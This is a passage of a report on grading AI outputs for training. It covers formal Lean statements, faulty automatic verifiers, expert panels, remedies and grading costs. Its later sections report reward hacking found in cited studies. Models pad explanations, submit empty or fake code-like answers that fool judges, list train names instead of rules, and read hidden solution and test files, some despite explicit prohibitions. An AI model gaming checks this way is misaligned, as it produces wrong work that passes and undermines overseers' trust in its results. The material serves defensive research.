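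There is a similar gap between benchmark scores and expert opinion outside programming. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, note that benchmarks often include only tasks that are easy to grade. They had AI models do tasks from Epoch AI's own work, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and judged the results by the standards they would apply to a colleague. In October 2026, the leading models scored 65% on average.

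*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that in a second round in November, none of six models met the standard for an employee. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra were roughly level at the top of Epoch AI's index, which combines many benchmarks. But on the hand-graded work, GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 percentage points below Claude Fable 5.2.

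Some of this difference has causes other than the grading method. The work tasks covered different skills from the benchmarks, and one model may be better at the things Epoch AI does. Hand grading also misses things. Still, someone choosing between the two models by their benchmark results would have had no reason to expect a difference this large.

### When the formal statement is not the intended theorem

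Proof assistants give a much stronger guarantee than tests, because a proof covers every case. In Lean, a widely used proof assistant, both the theorem and its proof are written in a precise computer language. A person fixes the statement of the theorem, and the model writes the proof. A small program checks that each step follows from earlier ones by the rules of logic. The model earns a reward if the proof passes with no steps left blank and no assumptions beyond the standard axioms. Unless the checker has a bug, the statement is then true exactly as written. A proof that glosses over its hardest step, as many did in First Proof, cannot pass.

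However, the formal statement may differ from the theorem its author intended. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a blog post, gives an example based on Fermat's Last Theorem, that $a^n+b^n=c^n$ has no solution in positive whole numbers when $n$ is 3 or more. A natural way to write this in Lean refers to all "natural numbers", but in Lean these include 0, and $0^3+0^3=0^3$. The formal statement is false, so no proof of it can pass, however good the model's argument for the real theorem is.

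The same oversight can turn a hard theorem into a trivial one. Suppose a mathematician wants a proof that a fourth power can be the sum of three other fourth powers, and writes

$$\exists\,a,b,c,d\in\mathbb{N}:\quad a^4+b^4+c^4=d^4.$$

Mathematicians did not find a solution in positive numbers until the 1980s. The smallest is

$$95{,}800^4+217{,}519^4+414{,}560^4=422{,}481^4.$$

But a model can set all four numbers to 0, and Lean will accept the proof. Requiring $d$ to be positive still allows the trivial solution $1^4+0^4+0^4=1^4$. The statement matches the intended theorem only if it requires $a$, $b$ and $c$ to all be positive. Lean will check a proof of any of these versions, and only a person who knows what the theorem is for can tell which version is right.

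Such mistakes also occur when people try to define exactly what counts as a solution. *Millennium Prize Problems in Lean 4* is a public collection of formal statements of seven famous problems, each with a million-dollar prize. A September 2026 review of the collection found that its version of the Hodge conjecture, a problem in geometry, was trivially true because the definitions ruled out every object the conjecture is about. In the statement of P versus NP, an encoding mistake had put every problem into the class NP. The contributors corrected the P versus NP statement and withdrew the Hodge statement as a target until someone rewrites it.

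Checking a statement can itself be a large job. Xena describes the company Axiom's proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of all finite groups. The definitions needed to understand the statement are in about 5,600 lines of AI-generated code, and the blog's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all the definitions of the exceptional groups in the list. The author thinks the best evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's system managed to prove it.

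A successful proof that every finite simple group is on the list protects against statements that are too strong. If a wrong definition left a real group off the list, the theorem would be false and nobody could prove it. But if a definition were too loose and let in groups that don't belong, the theorem would still be true, only weaker, so experts should look hardest for statements that are too weak.

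People can also easily overestimate how much of a paper a computer has checked if they read only that it comes with a Lean proof. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, many with Lean code. Xena counts 290 theorems with code, and for about 38 of them the code does not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had never claimed that it did. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, which had been open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is a corollary from the same paper.

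### What experts judged in the Yang–Mills proof

Yang–Mills theory describes the particles that carry the strong nuclear force. In October 2026, OpenAI produced a computer-checked proof that the theory exists as a well-defined mathematical object in four dimensions. Proving this is half of another prize problem. Lean confirmed that the proof was valid, but a committee of five outside experts still spent weeks reviewing it.

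On 3 November, Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* that they were checking whether the definitions and the problem statement matched the standard ones in physics and mathematics, and whether the Lean version agreed with the ordinary written argument. These checks did not require them to repeat the computer's work.

By 25 November, Douglas and colleagues had concluded that the formal theorem OpenAI first offered as its specification was slightly too weak to establish that the theory in the proof was Yang–Mills theory. They wrote stronger tests, and OpenAI's construction passed them. They also found that the proof did not properly credit the earlier work it relied on, a fault that proof checkers do not test for.

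The construction was already good enough, but the original theorem's conditions were too weak to show this. If a developer had used that theorem as a training target, a proof about a different theory that met those conditions would have earned the same reward. The statement of the problem in the Lean collection was much weaker still. A two-dimensional toy model could have satisfied its existence part, and the contributors have also withdrawn that statement.

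A specification for work at this level therefore needs review by people who did not write it. One way is to give a second expert only the formal version and ask for a plain-language description of everything it would accept. Loopholes are likely where this description differs from the original request. The second expert should not see the request first, or they may read its intended meaning into the formal version.

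The committee did its review after the proof was finished, when it had a single result to examine. In training, a model may produce thousands of answers to the same specification, so this kind of review should happen before the model produces them.

### Splitting a task between checks and experts

Most professional work has some parts that a program can check and others that need judgement. An organiser could divide them as follows.

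1. Ask experts to list what a good answer must do, before anyone considers which requirements are easy to check.
2. Decide for each requirement whether a program could have all the evidence it needs, and whether experts can state the rule exactly. If both are true, write a check. If only part of the requirement meets these conditions, split it.
3. Keep a written list of every requirement that the checks do not cover. Have a second expert compare this list with the specification.
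4. Run the checks first and send only the answers that pass to the expert graders, along with the list of what they still have to judge.
5. Require an answer to pass both parts. Do not add the two scores together.
6. Record the experts' verdicts on the unchecked requirements separately, and watch how they change as training continues.

For the hospital's program, the division might look like this.

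| Requirement | Who or what decides |
|---|---|
| The dose follows the written formula and never exceeds the maximum | Tests across the full range of weights |
| The program refuses negative or missing weights | Tests |
| The formula agrees with current medical guidance | A pharmacist, once, when writing the specification |
| Patients with certain conditions get a lower dose | A pharmacist lists the conditions, then tests cover them |
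| A nurse in a hurry would understand the warnings | Nurses, for each version |
| Other programmers can maintain the code | A programmer, for each version |

The fifth step matters because, when scores are added, a strong result on one part can make up for a failure on the other. If the checks and the experts' score each count for half, a program with the right doses and incomprehensible warnings gets 0.5, as does one with perfect warnings and dangerous doses. Multiplying the scores gives both programs 0. Adding up points caused the same problem with the medical checklist in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*. Under a strict rule, though, a model that never passes every check gets no reward to learn from, so the organiser may need to start with easier tasks.

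The fourth step reduces the amount of grading but can make the remaining errors harder to catch. If the checks remove most of the wrong answers, nearly all the remaining answers will be right, and people tend to miss rare errors. A mathematician who knows that Lean has accepted a proof may also read its introduction less critically. Planted errors can help here too, if the checks would let them through.

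### How much to hand over to checks

Training against experts is dangerous because it can make the errors they miss more common among the accepted answers. Within the limits of its specification, an automatic check prevents this for any error it always rejects. It can also catch errors that no grader on the panel would recognise. For example, OpenAI has retracted three of the 722 papers in its October release because of a sign error, and none of the three came with Lean code. However, more than half of the papers had no Lean code, so this could easily have happened by chance.

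These advantages are a good reason to check everything that experts can specify exactly. How much the checks help depends on whether they cover errors that the experts would miss. Suppose we add a check to the running example, with its 1,000 wrong and 1,000 correct answers, that passes every correct answer and catches all the errors except 100 that its specification does not cover.

| Grading | Wrong answers in the output after one round | After two rounds | False-pass rate after two rounds |
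|---|---|---|---|
| Experts only | 10% | 4.5% | 57% |
| Check only | 9.1% | 9.1% | 100% |
| Both, where the check misses errors that experts usually catch | 0.6% | 0.03% | 5% |
| Both, where the check misses the experts' blind-spot errors | 6.3% | 4.3% | 60% |

With the check alone, the model improves quickly and then stops, because the remaining wrong answers pass every time. With experts alone, it improves more slowly, but they go on rejecting some of those answers. Combining the two works very well if each catches errors the other misses. If the check catches only what experts already catch, it saves them work but hardly improves the result after two rounds. Organisers should therefore use planted-error trials to find out which errors experts miss, and try to write checks for those first. The false-rejection rate is 10% in every row except the second, where it is zero.

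A model won't necessarily neglect whatever the checks leave out, though the concern that it will is the main objection to relying on them. In the formula that Shapira and colleagues proved, a trait becomes rarer only if answers with it receive less reward on average than answers without it. So if clear warnings don't affect whether the hospital's program passes, rewarding passes neither encourages nor discourages the warnings.

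In practice, qualities that the tests don't check often lower the pass rate slightly. Suppose programs with clear warnings pass the tests 90% of the time, because the extra code sometimes causes a fault, while programs without them pass 95% of the time. Each round of copying multiplies the odds that a program has clear warnings by 90/95. If half of the programs have them initially, 37% do after ten rounds and only 6% after fifty. The warnings become rarer even though no test penalises them directly, and the pass rate rises slightly throughout.

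Wen and colleagues found a milder problem in their programming experiment. Rewarding programs for passing the two simplest tests did not improve their correctness on the full set of tests, though it did not noticeably lower it either.

The best answer to the objection is to keep the experts' verdicts on unchecked requirements as part of the reward. If they were left out because they are less reliable than a program, the model would get no reward for meeting those requirements. But a model can exploit these verdicts like any other expert grade, so they still need panels, planted errors and held-out graders. An organiser who can't afford expert verdicts during training can have a random sample of passing answers graded regularly to see whether the unchecked qualities are getting worse.

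## Testing automatic checks before and during training

An automatic check can have bugs even when its specification is right. It might, for example, read the wrong number from a solution or accept printed text in place of a working function. In training, every wrong answer the check accepts earns a reward. Organisers should therefore test a check much as they would a human grader, using answers they already know to be right or wrong, and keep testing it once training has begun.

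### Why wrong acceptances usually do more harm

Suppose a model gives 20 correct answers and 80 wrong ones. One check rejects all the wrong answers, but also 10 correct ones because of their format. Another passes all the correct answers, but also 10 wrong ones. Each check makes 10 mistakes. If the model copies the mix of accepted answers, as in the running example, the first check produces a model that is always right and uses the accepted format. The second produces a model that is wrong a third of the time, and more training doesn't fix this.

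In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained small models to add and subtract decimal numbers, using a check that contained deliberate errors. When the check rejected correct answers in one common format, the models stopped using that format and eventually did about as well as with a correct check. The damage lasted when the check also accepted wrong answers that were close to correct. Its false-pass rate rose to nearly 100% by about step 50, so almost every answer earned the same reward and learning stalled.

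*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies, describes other runs in which the check passed any answer containing a particular word. When the word was one that often opens a polite reply, the model added it and kept doing the sums, and its accuracy levelled off at 64.3%, compared with 85.6% under a correct check. When the word was associated with programming, the model began writing imitation code with invented results, and its accuracy fell to 0.6%.

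The initial error rate did not predict these outcomes. A check that passed wrong answers on only one side of the correct value caused a collapse. A check that passed them on both sides made more errors but caused only a stall. Perhaps the model learned to shift its answers toward one side.

Random errors are less dangerous because a model can't learn to cause them. If a check passes a share $\rho_+$ of wrong answers and rejects a share $\rho_-$ of correct ones, whatever they look like, the average reward for a correct answer exceeds that for a wrong one by

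$$J=1-\rho_+-\rho_-.$$

As long as $J$ is positive, training still favours correct answers, but more slowly. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained a model on simple Python tasks and reversed all the test results for randomly chosen questions. When they did this 20% of the time, the final score was within 1 percentage point of the 89% reached without errors. At 30%, it was about 2 points lower. These results are somewhat uncertain, and the true loss at 20% could be almost 3 points.

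Plesner and colleagues also replaced the tests with AI judges that predicted whether each program would pass. The model's best score was 90% with real tests, 87% with a larger judge, and 70% with a smaller one. These were single runs, and the judges differed in several ways. Still, the claim in the paper's title is best supported for random errors, and the errors of real checks are often not random.

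Wrong rejections can also stall learning. In common training methods, a model learns only from differences in reward between several answers to the same question, so it learns nothing from a question if the check rejects every answer. Suppose a model answers hard questions correctly 10% of the time and gives eight answers to each. A perfect check would pass at least one answer to 57% of the questions. If the check rejects half of the correct answers, this falls to 34%. If it rejects every correct answer to a certain kind of question, the model can't learn to answer that kind and may stop trying, as in Yue and Vance's experiment with former capitals.

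Ordinary checks can be strict enough to reject many correct answers. Gupta and Joshi report that rule-based checkers rejected 7 to 14% of correct answers in mathematics and 42 to 65% in general science.

### A test procedure

An organiser can test a check before training as follows.

1. Collect answers that experts have confirmed as correct, in as many forms as a competent person might use.
2. Alter them in ways that should not matter, such as writing 0.5 for 1/2, changing the spacing or renaming a variable. The check should still pass them.
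3. Alter them in ways that should matter, such as reversing a sign, leaving out a requirement or adding a second answer that contradicts the first. The check should now reject them.
4. Try empty, incomplete, malformed and extremely long answers. Record whether the check judged each one wrong or simply could not read it.
5. Run a slower, more exact check on the same answers and on real answers from the model, and have a person examine every disagreement.
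6. Repair the faults, then repeat the test with new alterations.

The second step can reveal large problems. In an audit that Gupta and Joshi describe, four configurations of widely used mathematics checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of rewritten answers that were mathematically identical to the correct one. Two configurations of the same software disagreed on half of these answers, so an organiser needs to test the exact settings that training will use. The fourth step matters most for AI judges, some of which have approved answers with no content. In one experiment, 5 of 10 training runs against an AI judge collapsed, mostly because the model had learned to submit empty answers.

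Software engineers call this kind of testing fuzzing. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (Ray, June 2026) applied it to checks for arithmetic answers, commands to software tools and short programs. Ray wrote a deliberately faulty version and a strict version of each check, then gave both the same altered answers. The faulty checks passed 83% of the wrong arithmetic answers, 87% of the wrong commands and 56% of the wrong programs, while the strict checks passed none.

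Ray designed both the faults and the alterations, so these figures are weak evidence of how common such faults are, but they are more useful for showing which repairs matter. For arithmetic, requiring a clearly marked final answer cut the false-pass rate from 83% to 23%, and a tighter numerical tolerance eliminated the remaining false passes. For commands, the biggest improvement came from checking the fields' values as well as their names. For programs, Ray had to stop the check from counting printed text as a result and add hidden tests, which the model never sees.

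Ray showed that a search needs little feedback to find a fault, though without training a language model. In 94 of 100 trials, a search through a fixed set of answer templates took at most two attempts to find a wrong arithmetic answer that passed the check.

Ray also tested three checkers that developers use. One mathematics checker passed 10 of 60 answers that Ray's stricter rule counted as wrong. All 10 mentioned the right value without marking it as the final answer. A second mathematics checker passed none of the 60, but it could read only 76 of the 100 answers in the full test, compared with 90 for the first. The third checker rejected all 80 wrong commands, but it could not read any of them.

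The stricter check in the fifth step can also be wrong, so a person has to examine the cases where the checks disagree. Gupta and Joshi describe a comparison in which the original tests passed about 15% of the programs that an extended set of tests rejected. On inspection, only about half of these disputed programs were wrong.

A check can also look sound until a model trains against it, as happened with *Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026), a set of tasks for AI agents on a simulated phone. A program compares the agent's actions with the correct ones, and an AI judge assesses free text such as emails. An agent trained using the first version of this check found a weakness in the search tasks, where only the final message counts. It filled that message with increasingly complicated text that resembled code and contained no real answer, and the judge accepted it. Adding a separate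 check of the message's style prevented this in later runs.

Froger and colleagues also tested their check with alterations of both kinds. They point out that such tests catch only the faults that someone anticipates, so they labelled 450 real attempts by hand as well. When the check passed an attempt, it was right 99% of the time, and it passed 95% of the correct attempts. For an AI judge that received all the same criteria in a single prompt, the figures were 53% and 83%. The attempts came from agents built on various models, so the 99% may not hold for a model trained to pass the check.

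### What models learn from faulty checks

Most studies can only estimate how much a faulty check harms a model, because nobody knows the true score of every answer. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, November 2026) avoided this problem by using computer security rules that allow or block a request. The model had to explain each decision by naming the features of the request that caused it, such as the user's role. There were only ten features and 124,416 possible requests, so a program could work out exactly which features mattered.

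The team trained a small model against an exact check and against versions of it with particular faults. The exact check scored every answer in the background. Before training, the team measured each check's selection error, which is how often it prefers the worse of two explanations, counting a tie as half an error.

| What the check rewards | Selection error before training | True score after training (0.731 before) |
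|---|---|---|
| Naming exactly the features that matter | 0% | 0.838 and 0.905 |
| Naming enough features to settle the decision, with no penalty for extra ones | 21% | 0.667 and 0.639 |
| Naming the features that matter, with no penalty for extra ones | 13% | 0.692 |
| Only the correct decision, allow or block | 50% | 0.714 |
| The exact rule, but with each feature misread 15% of the time | 14% | 0.678 and 0.648 |
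| The exact rule, but with some related features treated as one | 3% | 0.844 and 0.806 |

Where two scores appear, the team ran the training twice. The checks with no penalty for extra features taught the model to pad its explanations. In one run, the average number of features it named rose from about 5 to nearly 9. The check that covered only the decision soon passed almost everything, so 137 of 150 training steps gave the model nothing to learn from.

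Random misreading did about as much harm as padding. With ten features, misreading each one 15% of the time affects about 80% of the explanations, which may explain the apparent conflict with the results for random errors above.

Arunkumar and colleagues summarised the harm as

$$\text{damage}\approx\beta\,s\,u,$$

where damage is the true score lost compared with exact training, $s$ is the selection error and $u$ is the share of training steps in which answers to the same question received different rewards. The constant $\beta$ was 1.81 for checks that overrated answers and 0.77 for checks that underrated them. The team fitted this formula after seeing the results. In a second implementation, the constants were only 0.57 and 0.18, though overrating was still worse. The check that rewarded naming enough features did some damage in all ten further runs, but between 0.02 and 0.10 points, compared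 with about 0.22 originally. The selection error is therefore a cheap way to compare possible checks, but not to forecast the exact loss.

Models can also learn to avoid the intended task. *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, April 2026) gave models descriptions of trains and asked for a general rule for which ones went east, such as "trains with a red car go east". The check only tested whether an answer sorted the given trains correctly, so a model could pass by listing the eastbound trains by name. To detect this, the team renamed the trains and cars and tested the same answer again, because a general rule would still work after the renaming but a list of names would not.

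Across 1,000 tasks, GPT-5 took this shortcut 4 times and the smaller GPT-5 nano 368 times, including on 74% of the hardest tasks. GPT-5 mini's count rose from zero at its lowest reasoning setting to more than 80 at its highest. Models that Helff and colleagues believe were trained without automatic checks never took the shortcut. However, companies do not fully disclose their training methods, and these models differ in many other ways.

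A controlled training experiment by Helff and colleagues gives stronger evidence. They trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter model, one with the original check and one with the renaming built in. With the original check, the reward and the score after renaming rose together until about step 250. The reward then kept rising while the score after renaming levelled off, and by step 500 they were about 3.5 points apart on a 10-point scale. No gap appeared in the copy trained with the renaming built in. An organiser who tested the first copy only during its first 200 steps would have seen almost nothing wrong.

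### Checklists scored by an AI judge

A checklist written by experts and scored by an AI judge falls between an automatic check and human grading. The experts decide in advance what a good answer must contain, as they would for a specification, but the judge still has to interpret each item.

Mahmoud and colleagues compared a weak judge with a stronger one in May 2026. On answers from an untrained model, the weak judge wrongly credited about 10% of all medical items and 20% of all science items, while the stronger judge wrongly credited about 5% in each subject. Training with the weak judge raised the share of new credits that three leading models all rejected from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the stronger judge, that share stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science, with no upward trend.

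Both judges made the same kinds of mistake. In 36% of cases, the judge gave credit for an item with several parts when the answer met only some of them. In 35%, it credited something the answer only implied or didn't support, and in the rest it accepted a related point in place of the required one. Experts can make the first mistake less likely by splitting items such as "names the drug and gives its maximum dose" into two. Asking the judge to quote the passage that earns each credit may help with the others, though the study did not test either remedy.

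A stronger judge cannot make up for a poor checklist. About 90% of the points in these checklists were for including something, and only 9% were for being correct or leaving out something undesirable. Training raised the share the model satisfied from 27.6% to 42.5% for the first kind but lowered it slightly for the second. When AI judges rated medical answers without the checklist, their ratings of overall quality were 2.3 points lower on a seven-point scale after training with the weak judge and about 1 point lower after training with the stronger one. Experts who write checklists should therefore deduct points for serious errors and padding, or require a separate judgement of the whole answer.

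### Auditing answers that pass

*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) proves that the rewards recorded during training can't show which accepted answers are wrong. The check gives an accepted answer the same reward whether it is right or wrong, so the training records would be identical if every accepted answer were correct. Detecting the errors requires other information about correctness, for example from auditing a sample of the accepted answers.

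Moya and colleagues also used audits to correct the training. Their small model had to replace the digits in a sequence according to given rules, but the check covered only the last two digits. Each question included a misleading hint in which only those two digits were right. After ordinary training, 99.4% of the model's answers passed the check, but only 2.2% were correct.

The correction made answers that an audit had found wrong less likely, but left out any part of that change that would slow the rise in the pass rate. If fewer wrong answers pass while the pass rate keeps rising, the number of correct answers must increase. When every passing answer was audited, 97.2% of the final answers were correct, compared with 95.2% when a random quarter were audited.

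The result is encouraging, but the audits took no expert time and were never wrong. An organiser with 10,000 passing answers would have to audit 2,500 of them, which would take experts 625 hours at 15 minutes per answer.

Checking whether a problem exists takes much less work than correcting it this way. If 5% of passing answers are wrong, a random sample of 60 has a 95% chance of containing at least one wrong answer. If only 1% are wrong, the chance falls to 45%, so the organiser should add answers on which two checks disagree and answers in a style that has recently become common. Auditors should also see some rejected answers, without knowing which answers passed. This keeps wrong answers from becoming too rare to notice and can reveal wrong rejections. In one audit that Gupta and Joshi cite, 38.5% of the rejected answers were correct.

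For agents that work on a computer, an organiser can also plant a weakness and record whether the agent uses it. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Roth, Bercovich and Efroni, 2026) put the solution and the tests for each of 89 coding tasks in a folder that the agent could open. When given no warning, GPT-5.6 Sol opened these files in 34.5% of tasks and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 47.7%. A notice in the folder explained what the files were for but did not forbid reading them, so some of these agents may not have knowingly broken any rule.

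With a general instruction to avoid unintended solutions, the rate fell to 15.9% for GPT-5.6 Sol but was 59.8% for Gemini. When the instructions named the folder and forbade reading it, GPT-5.6 Sol never read it, but Gemini did in 16.3% of tasks. Hidden tests should therefore be stored where the agent can't reach them. Roth and colleagues detected only exploits of the weaknesses they had planted, so the true rates of reward hacking may be higher.

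### Choosing a remedy

The evidence for the main remedies comes from different kinds of error, so their gains are not directly comparable.

| Remedy | Evidence in its favour | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger scorer | Wrong credits stopped rising in Mahmoud and colleagues' experiments | It can't repair a poor checklist |
| Hidden tests and repaired loopholes | Repairs to agent tasks cut reward hacking from 6.5% to 0.8% without reducing success, according to Gupta and Joshi | Someone has to find each loophole |
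| Noise correction | Gains of 1 to 3 percentage points over an uncorrected rule-based check, according to Gupta and Joshi | It assumes that the model can't learn to cause the errors |
| Early stopping | It limits the damage once an outside score stops rising | The fault remains, and learning ends |

A more accurate scorer can help less than expected. Gupta and Joshi describe one that was far better than a common rule-based checker at judging existing answers but improved the trained model by only 0.8 points. Another method had an AI model recheck answers that a rule had rejected, and gained 2.6 to 2.8 points while adding 6% to training time. This method can correct wrong rejections, but to catch wrong acceptances, an organiser would also have to get the accepted answers rechecked.

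New tests also need to be checked. In one study, 62% of the tests that AI models wrote to close loopholes wrongly rejected the known correct solution.

Noise correction adjusts each reward for the check's known error rates. If $r$ is 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, the corrected reward is

$$\frac{r-\rho_+}{1-\rho_+-\rho_-}.$$

With a false-pass rate of 10% and a false-rejection rate of 20%, the corrected reward is 1.29 for a pass and −0.14 for a fail. Correct answers average 1 and wrong ones 0, as they would under a perfect check. But if the model finds a kind of wrong answer that always passes, it gets 1.29 for each one. Gupta and Joshi found no test of these corrections against errors that a model can learn to cause.

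Early stopping depends on frequent audits. In Egashira and colleagues' experiment, the check was already passing nearly every wrong answer by step 50, so an audit at step 100 would have come too late. They also tried alternating between the faulty check and an exact one. When they used the exact check every tenth step, training that would have stalled was only delayed. Preventing a collapse required the exact check every second step, which is rarely practical if a person has to do it.

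The most sensible order is therefore to repair known faults, then use the strongest scorer the budget allows, and rely on audits to decide when to stop. Noise correction is worth adding only when the errors appear random. The evidence for this advice is limited. Only seven of the studies Gupta and Joshi reviewed tested defences during training against wrong acceptances that a model can learn to exploit, and each covered only one task or a few models.

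Repaired checks also need retesting. In one of those studies, researchers retrained an AI judge to reject the meaningless answers that had fooled it. The average number of wrong acceptances per training run fell from 655 to 42, and none of the runs that had collapsed before did so again. But when the researchers searched again, they found other meaningless answers that the repaired judges accepted 9 to 31% of the time.

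## Combining the defences under a fixed budget

A grading process can apply several defences in turn, so that a wrong answer passes only if all of them miss it. How much another defence helps depends on which errors the earlier ones have already caught. Its cost depends mostly on how many answers experts still have to read.

### What each layer adds

All the figures in this example are assumptions. A model gives 10,000 answers, of which 3,000 are wrong. One expert passes 30% of the wrong answers and rejects 10% of the correct ones, so 900 wrong answers get through.

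If we add an automatic check whose specification covers the errors in 1,800 of the wrong answers, it misses 5% of those, or 90, and can't detect the other 1,200. That leaves 1,290 wrong answers for the expert, who accepts 387. The check also rejects 2% of the correct answers.

Next, a second expert reads everything the first accepted, and an answer passes only if both accept it. If the experts miss errors independently, the second misses 30% of the 387 errors the first missed, which leaves 116. If the second misses 70% of them, 271 remain.

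| Layers (assumed figures) | Wrong answers accepted, of 3,000 | Correct answers rejected, of 7,000 | Answers read by experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| One expert | 900 | 700 | 10,000 |
| Check, then one expert | 387 | 826 | 8,150 |
| Check, then two experts with independent misses | 116 | 1,443 | 14,711 |
| Check, then two experts, with the second fooled 70% of the time | 271 | 1,443 | 14,711 |

The 70% is close to the miss rate of second readers in a Dutch breast screening programme. In *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading*, Coolen, Voogd and colleagues (2018) followed 99,013 screenings for about two years. The first radiologist missed 250 of the 866 cancers, or 29%. A second radiologist, who did not know the first one's verdict, caught 82 of those 250 and missed the other 67%. Some of the cancers that both missed were probably not yet visible on the scan,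 so the miss rate for visible cancers may be lower. The second reading also led to the recall of another 530 healthy women, between six and seven for each extra cancer found.

The table describes answers before optimisation. Of the 387 wrong answers that pass the check and one expert, 360 contain errors that the specification does not cover. If the model's next wrong answers have the same mix as these 387, the check and the expert would both accept 28% of them, up from 13%. The expert alone would accept 30%, so the check would catch only 7% of the wrong answers that the expert accepts, down from 57%. A second expert who is fooled 70% of the time would lower the rate to about 20%, at least until the model finds errors that fool both experts.

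The check helps much more when the model can often find the right answer. If the model copies the whole mix of accepted answers, including the correct ones, 4.5% of its output is wrong after two rounds with one expert. Adding the check lowers that to about 2%.

### What experts charge and how long they take

Published grading times range from minutes to days. In *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), professionals compared AI work with human work on 220 tasks from their own occupations, such as preparing a spreadsheet or a legal memo. Reviewing a piece of work took 109 minutes on average, which cost $86 at median wages for those occupations. The true cost was probably higher because the graders were unusually experienced.

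Medical examples tend to take less time. *JHealthBench-L* (2026), a Japanese test of medical AI, planned 30 minutes for a physician to create each case and 15 minutes for each of two reviewers, and paid about 11,000 yen per case. In *Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation* (2026), clinicians took 17.7 minutes on average to write a checklist for grading one case. At $100 an hour, that cost about $29.50, compared with 2 cents for a checklist written by an AI model.

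Mercor, a company that recruits experts for AI developers, reports an average contracted rate of $90 an hour, up from the $86 that Fortune (2026) reported in January. AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card* shows median advertised rates for work in law, medicine and finance ranging from $24 an hour on one platform to $300 on another on 4 December 2026. An organiser presumably also pays the platform's fee.

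Research mathematics is among the more expensive kinds of work to grade. In First Proof's second batch, 30 referees met for two days to grade 39 solutions. If they all worked two full eight-hour days, each solution took about 12 hours of expert time, worth about $1,100 at $90 an hour. Abouzaid and colleagues report that ChatGPT 5.5 Pro produced its solutions to all ten problems for $117.

Checking an AI reviewer's comments can cost more than running the software. In Litvak's test, GPT-5.5 cost about 4 cents for each planted error it caught and made 7.2 comments per catch. The commercial tool Refine.ink cost $8.77 and made 5.4 comments per catch. If an expert paid $90 an hour needs three minutes to check each comment, the total cost per catch, including the software, is about $32 with GPT-5.5 and $33 with Refine.ink. The software's price hardly matters in that case, and an organiser should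 compare tools by how much expert time each catch takes.

### Software with good tests

Suppose the 10,000 answers are programs, and the organiser already has the check and one expert. An expert takes half an hour to read a program, which costs $45. The table compares three ways to remove some of the 387 wrong programs that still pass. Costs are net of the expert reading that better tests make unnecessary, and all figures are assumptions.

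| Next step | Net cost | Wrong answers removed | Extra correct answers rejected | Cost per wrong answer removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repair the tests so that they miss 1% of covered errors instead of 5% (100 hours) | $5,800 | 22 | 0 | $270 |
| Write tests for half of the uncovered errors (400 hours) | $4,200 | 171 | 123 | $25 |
| Add a second expert, fooled 70% of the time | $295,000 | 116 | 617 | $2,500 |

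Extending the specification is the best use of money here. The figure of 400 hours for the new tests is a guess, but even at 4,000 hours, each wrong answer removed would cost about $1,900, still less than with a second expert. Repairing the existing tests removes few errors because the expert already catches most of the errors those tests miss.

The example assumes that the tests are good. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes a check of this assumption for SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark with 731 public tasks. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks, and five engineers reviewed each one. They judged low-coverage tests, which can pass incomplete work, to be the main fault in 9.4% of all 731 tasks. AI agents that investigated the same tasks put the figure at only 4.1%. If each review took an hour, the engineers' work would cost about $130,000. The engineers reviewed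 only flagged tasks, so an organiser who copies the method should add a random sample of the others.

Some requirements, such as whether colleagues can maintain the code, will never have a good test. A second expert may then be the only option, but programmers reject a lot of each other's work. In METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), maintainers accepted only 68% of 47 human-written patches that the same projects had already merged. If the second expert in the table rejected 32% of correct programs instead of 10%, the extra false rejections would rise from 617 to nearly 2,000. Asking the second expert about specific faults would be better than asking whether they would accept the program.

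### Medical advice without tests

Now suppose the answers are medical advice and no program can check them. One physician accepts 900 of the 3,000 wrong answers and 6,300 of the 7,000 correct ones. Each reading takes 15 minutes and costs $25, at $100 an hour.

The organiser could hire another physician or someone with different training, such as a pharmacist. Breast screening offers a comparison. In *Inter-observer variability in mammography screening* (Duijm, Louwman and colleagues, 2009), one radiologist caught 63.9% of cancers. If every suspicion led to a recall, adding a second radiologist would have raised this to 68.8%, and adding two radiographers instead would have raised it to 75.2%. The radiographers would also have raised the share of women recalled from 1.24% to 1.96%, so part of the gain came from flagging more scans.

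Radiologists reviewed the scans of the 713 women whom only the radiographers had flagged. They recalled 122, of whom 36 had cancer, and dismissed the other 591, of whom 28 had cancer. The review therefore kept 56% of the extra cancers the radiographers had flagged and removed 87% of the extra false alarms.

The last row of the next table applies those two percentages to a pharmacist's objections. The other figures are assumptions. The pharmacist is fooled by half the errors that fooled the physician, but rejects 15% of correct answers instead of 10%. Attaching patients' records and drug references costs $7 an answer, including extra reading time.

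| Next step | Cost | Wrong answers removed, of 900 | Extra correct answers rejected | Cost per wrong answer removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attach records and references | $70,000 | 200 | 0 | $350 |
| Add a second physician, fooled 70% of the time | $180,000 | 270 | 630 | $670 |
| Add a pharmacist who can reject answers | $180,000 | 450 | 945 | $400 |
| Add a pharmacist, with a physician ruling on each objection | $215,000 | 253 | 125 | $850 |

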